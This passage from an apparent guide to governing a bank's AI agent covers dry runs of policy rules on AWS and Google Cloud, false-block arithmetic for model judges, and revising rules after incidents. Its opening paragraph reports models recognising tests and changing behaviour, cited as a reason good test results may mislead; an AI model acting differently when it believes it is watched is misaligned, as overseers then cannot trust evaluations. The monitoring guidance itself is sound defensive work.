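Even 3,000 clean trials show only how the agent behaves under test conditions. Fraudsters will look for requests that nobody tested, and the agent may act differently if it recognises a test. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the conversations contained evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected what it did, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. This makes it hard to know how far to discount a good result.

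### Dry runs on live traffic

A dry run uses requests from real customers, including ones that no tester would have thought of. Amazon and Google both offer dry runs, with different controls.

AWS lets a deployer put a single rule into log-only mode while the others stay in force. New rules take effect at once unless the deployer chooses this mode. The log shows when the rule applied and when it would have changed the decision, which AWS calls a decision flip. If the number of flips stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. A second setting puts the whole engine into log-only mode, so it enforces no rules.

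Putting a single rule into log-only mode can cause problems because the engine denies anything that no active rule permits. AWS's translation of R2 is the bank's only permission for transfers, so every transfer fails while that rule is in log-only mode. For R6, which is a prohibition, the log can be misleading. If R1 is also in log-only mode, no active rule permits refunds, so the engine already denies them all and the log shows no decisions that R6 would change. But R6 will start blocking refunds once both rules are in force. For its launch, the bank should therefore make all the rules active and put the whole engine into log-only mode. The single-rule setting is better for prohibitions added later.

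Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry run in which Google's model judge evaluates every tool call and logs a verdict and a reason, but blocks nothing. The setting covers all the rules on a connection, so a deployer that turns it on to try one new rule also stops enforcing the old ones. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends that, before enforcing any controls, deployers compile a report of all the calls those controls would have blocked.

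A reviewer should look for several things in these logs:

- Compliant calls that the rule would block. It helps to group them by rule and reason, because a hundred false blocks may have a single cause, such as a wrong time zone.
- Violations that the rule would allow. Nothing marks these in the log, so the reviewer has to read a sample of the allowed calls, including some just below a limit.
- Rules that never apply. Perhaps nobody has tried the forbidden action, or perhaps the rule looks for a field that is always empty.
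- Correct verdicts with bad reasons. A judge that blocks a fraudulent refund because the customer was rude may allow the next one if the customer is polite.
- Calls with no verdict. Google's possible causes include an inactive engine and streamed responses, and AWS warns that log-only evaluation is sometimes incomplete.

The log can't show exactly what enforcement would do, because forbidden calls go through during a dry run. If a customer moves $60,000 and then $20,000, R3 flags both transfers. Under enforcement, the engine would deny the first transfer. It would then allow the second if it leaves denied calls out of the total.

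A dry run also doesn't show how the agent would respond to a block. In FORGE's tests, agents usually finished an airline task after a block, but they rarely finished a harmless AgentDojo task after one. To measure how its own agent responds, the bank could first enforce its rules for a small share of new sessions. Microsoft suggests 5% and then 25% for a new version of an agent. A rule in a dry run doesn't block anything, so the bank should keep the limits in its transfer and refund systems in force throughout.

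### How many blocks are right

The dry run lets the bank estimate two error rates. The false-block rate is the share of compliant calls that a check stops, and the missed-violation rate is the share of violations that it lets through. As with R5's detector, most blocks can be wrong even if the false-block rate is low.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and ten of them break a rule. A model judge checks every call, catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of compliant calls. On average, it stops 9.5 violations a day but also blocks about 200 compliant calls (2% of 9,990), so fewer than 5% of the calls it blocks are violations.

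Now suppose that code correctly settles 9,500 of the calls, including six of the violations, and the judge sees only the other 500:

| | Judge checks all calls | Code settles 9,500, judge checks 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations stopped, of 10 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Compliant calls blocked | 200 | 10 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 4.5% | 50% |

The judge reviews far fewer compliant calls than before, though it is no more accurate. Its error rate may rise, because the calls that code can't settle are probably harder to judge. But even if it wrongly blocked 10% of them, there would be about 50 false blocks a day instead of 200.

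If the judge has to check everything, reducing false blocks raises the share of blocks that are correct much more than catching more violations does. Catching every violation would raise this share only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while halving the false-block rate would raise it to 8.7%. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports real figures for a related task, in which Claude Fable 5 assesses its own conversations for misuse. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A judge with these rates would be right in about 7% of its blocks at the bank. Anthropic's method also gives each conversation a priority for human review, which makes more sense than automatic blocking when so few blocks would be correct.

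Rare violations are also hard to find in a dry run. With ten violations in 10,000 calls, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 74% of the time, so the reviewer should also read every call of the riskiest kinds, such as transfers to a new account.

### Changing the rules after an incident

Suppose the agent refunds the same $600 hotel charge twice within half an hour. The bank should first save the session as a test case and confirm that the current rules fail it. Then it has to find the fault, which could be in the rule, the facts, the code or the connection between the monitor and the tool. Here the fault is in R6, which doesn't limit an approval to one refund. The bank changes the wording of R6 and then the code, runs all its tests again, and does a dry run of the new version. It should keep the old version and record why it was changed and who approved the change.

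If a new rule causes trouble, AWS lets the deployer return it to log-only mode. This lifts a prohibition such as R6, but switching R2 to log-only mode would stop all transfers.

Changing a rule that depends on history also interrupts customers, because AWS ends the open sessions. The next call in each session fails with an error, so the bank's software has to start a new session, with an empty history, and send the call again. A good time for such a change is just after refunds stop at 17:00 UTC. R4 and R6 look back an hour at most, so the lost history would not matter to them the next morning. No time of day is safe for R3, which looks back 12 hours, so the cap in the bank's transfer system has to make up for the lost history.

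The bank should also rerun its tests when the model or a tool changes. A new model may call the tools in a different order, and R2 and R3 would not cover a new payment tool until someone extended them. If the bank replaces its model judge, it should run the old and new judges on the same cases, because a change in scores may come from the judge rather than the agent.

Investigating an incident requires a record of each decision. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) states that the system logs all policy evaluations. Google's sample log entry includes the tool, verdict and reason, but not the version of the rule. For a refund that R6 blocked, the bank would want something like this:

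| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and session | 10:20 UTC, session 5512 |
| Call | `issue_refund`, charge 119, $800 |
| Verdict | Denied |
| Deciding rule | R6, version 3 |
| Other rules | R1, version 2, permitted the call |
| Facts | Amount of $800 in the call; one approval in the past 30 minutes, for charge 118 |

For a model judge, the record also needs the model's version, its instructions and its stated reason. Staff can see from this entry that the supervisor approved a different charge. They can also run a new version of R6 on a month of old records before trying it on live traffic. But if the log contains the full text of every dispute description that R5 blocks, the Social Security numbers end up in the log instead of the dispute files.
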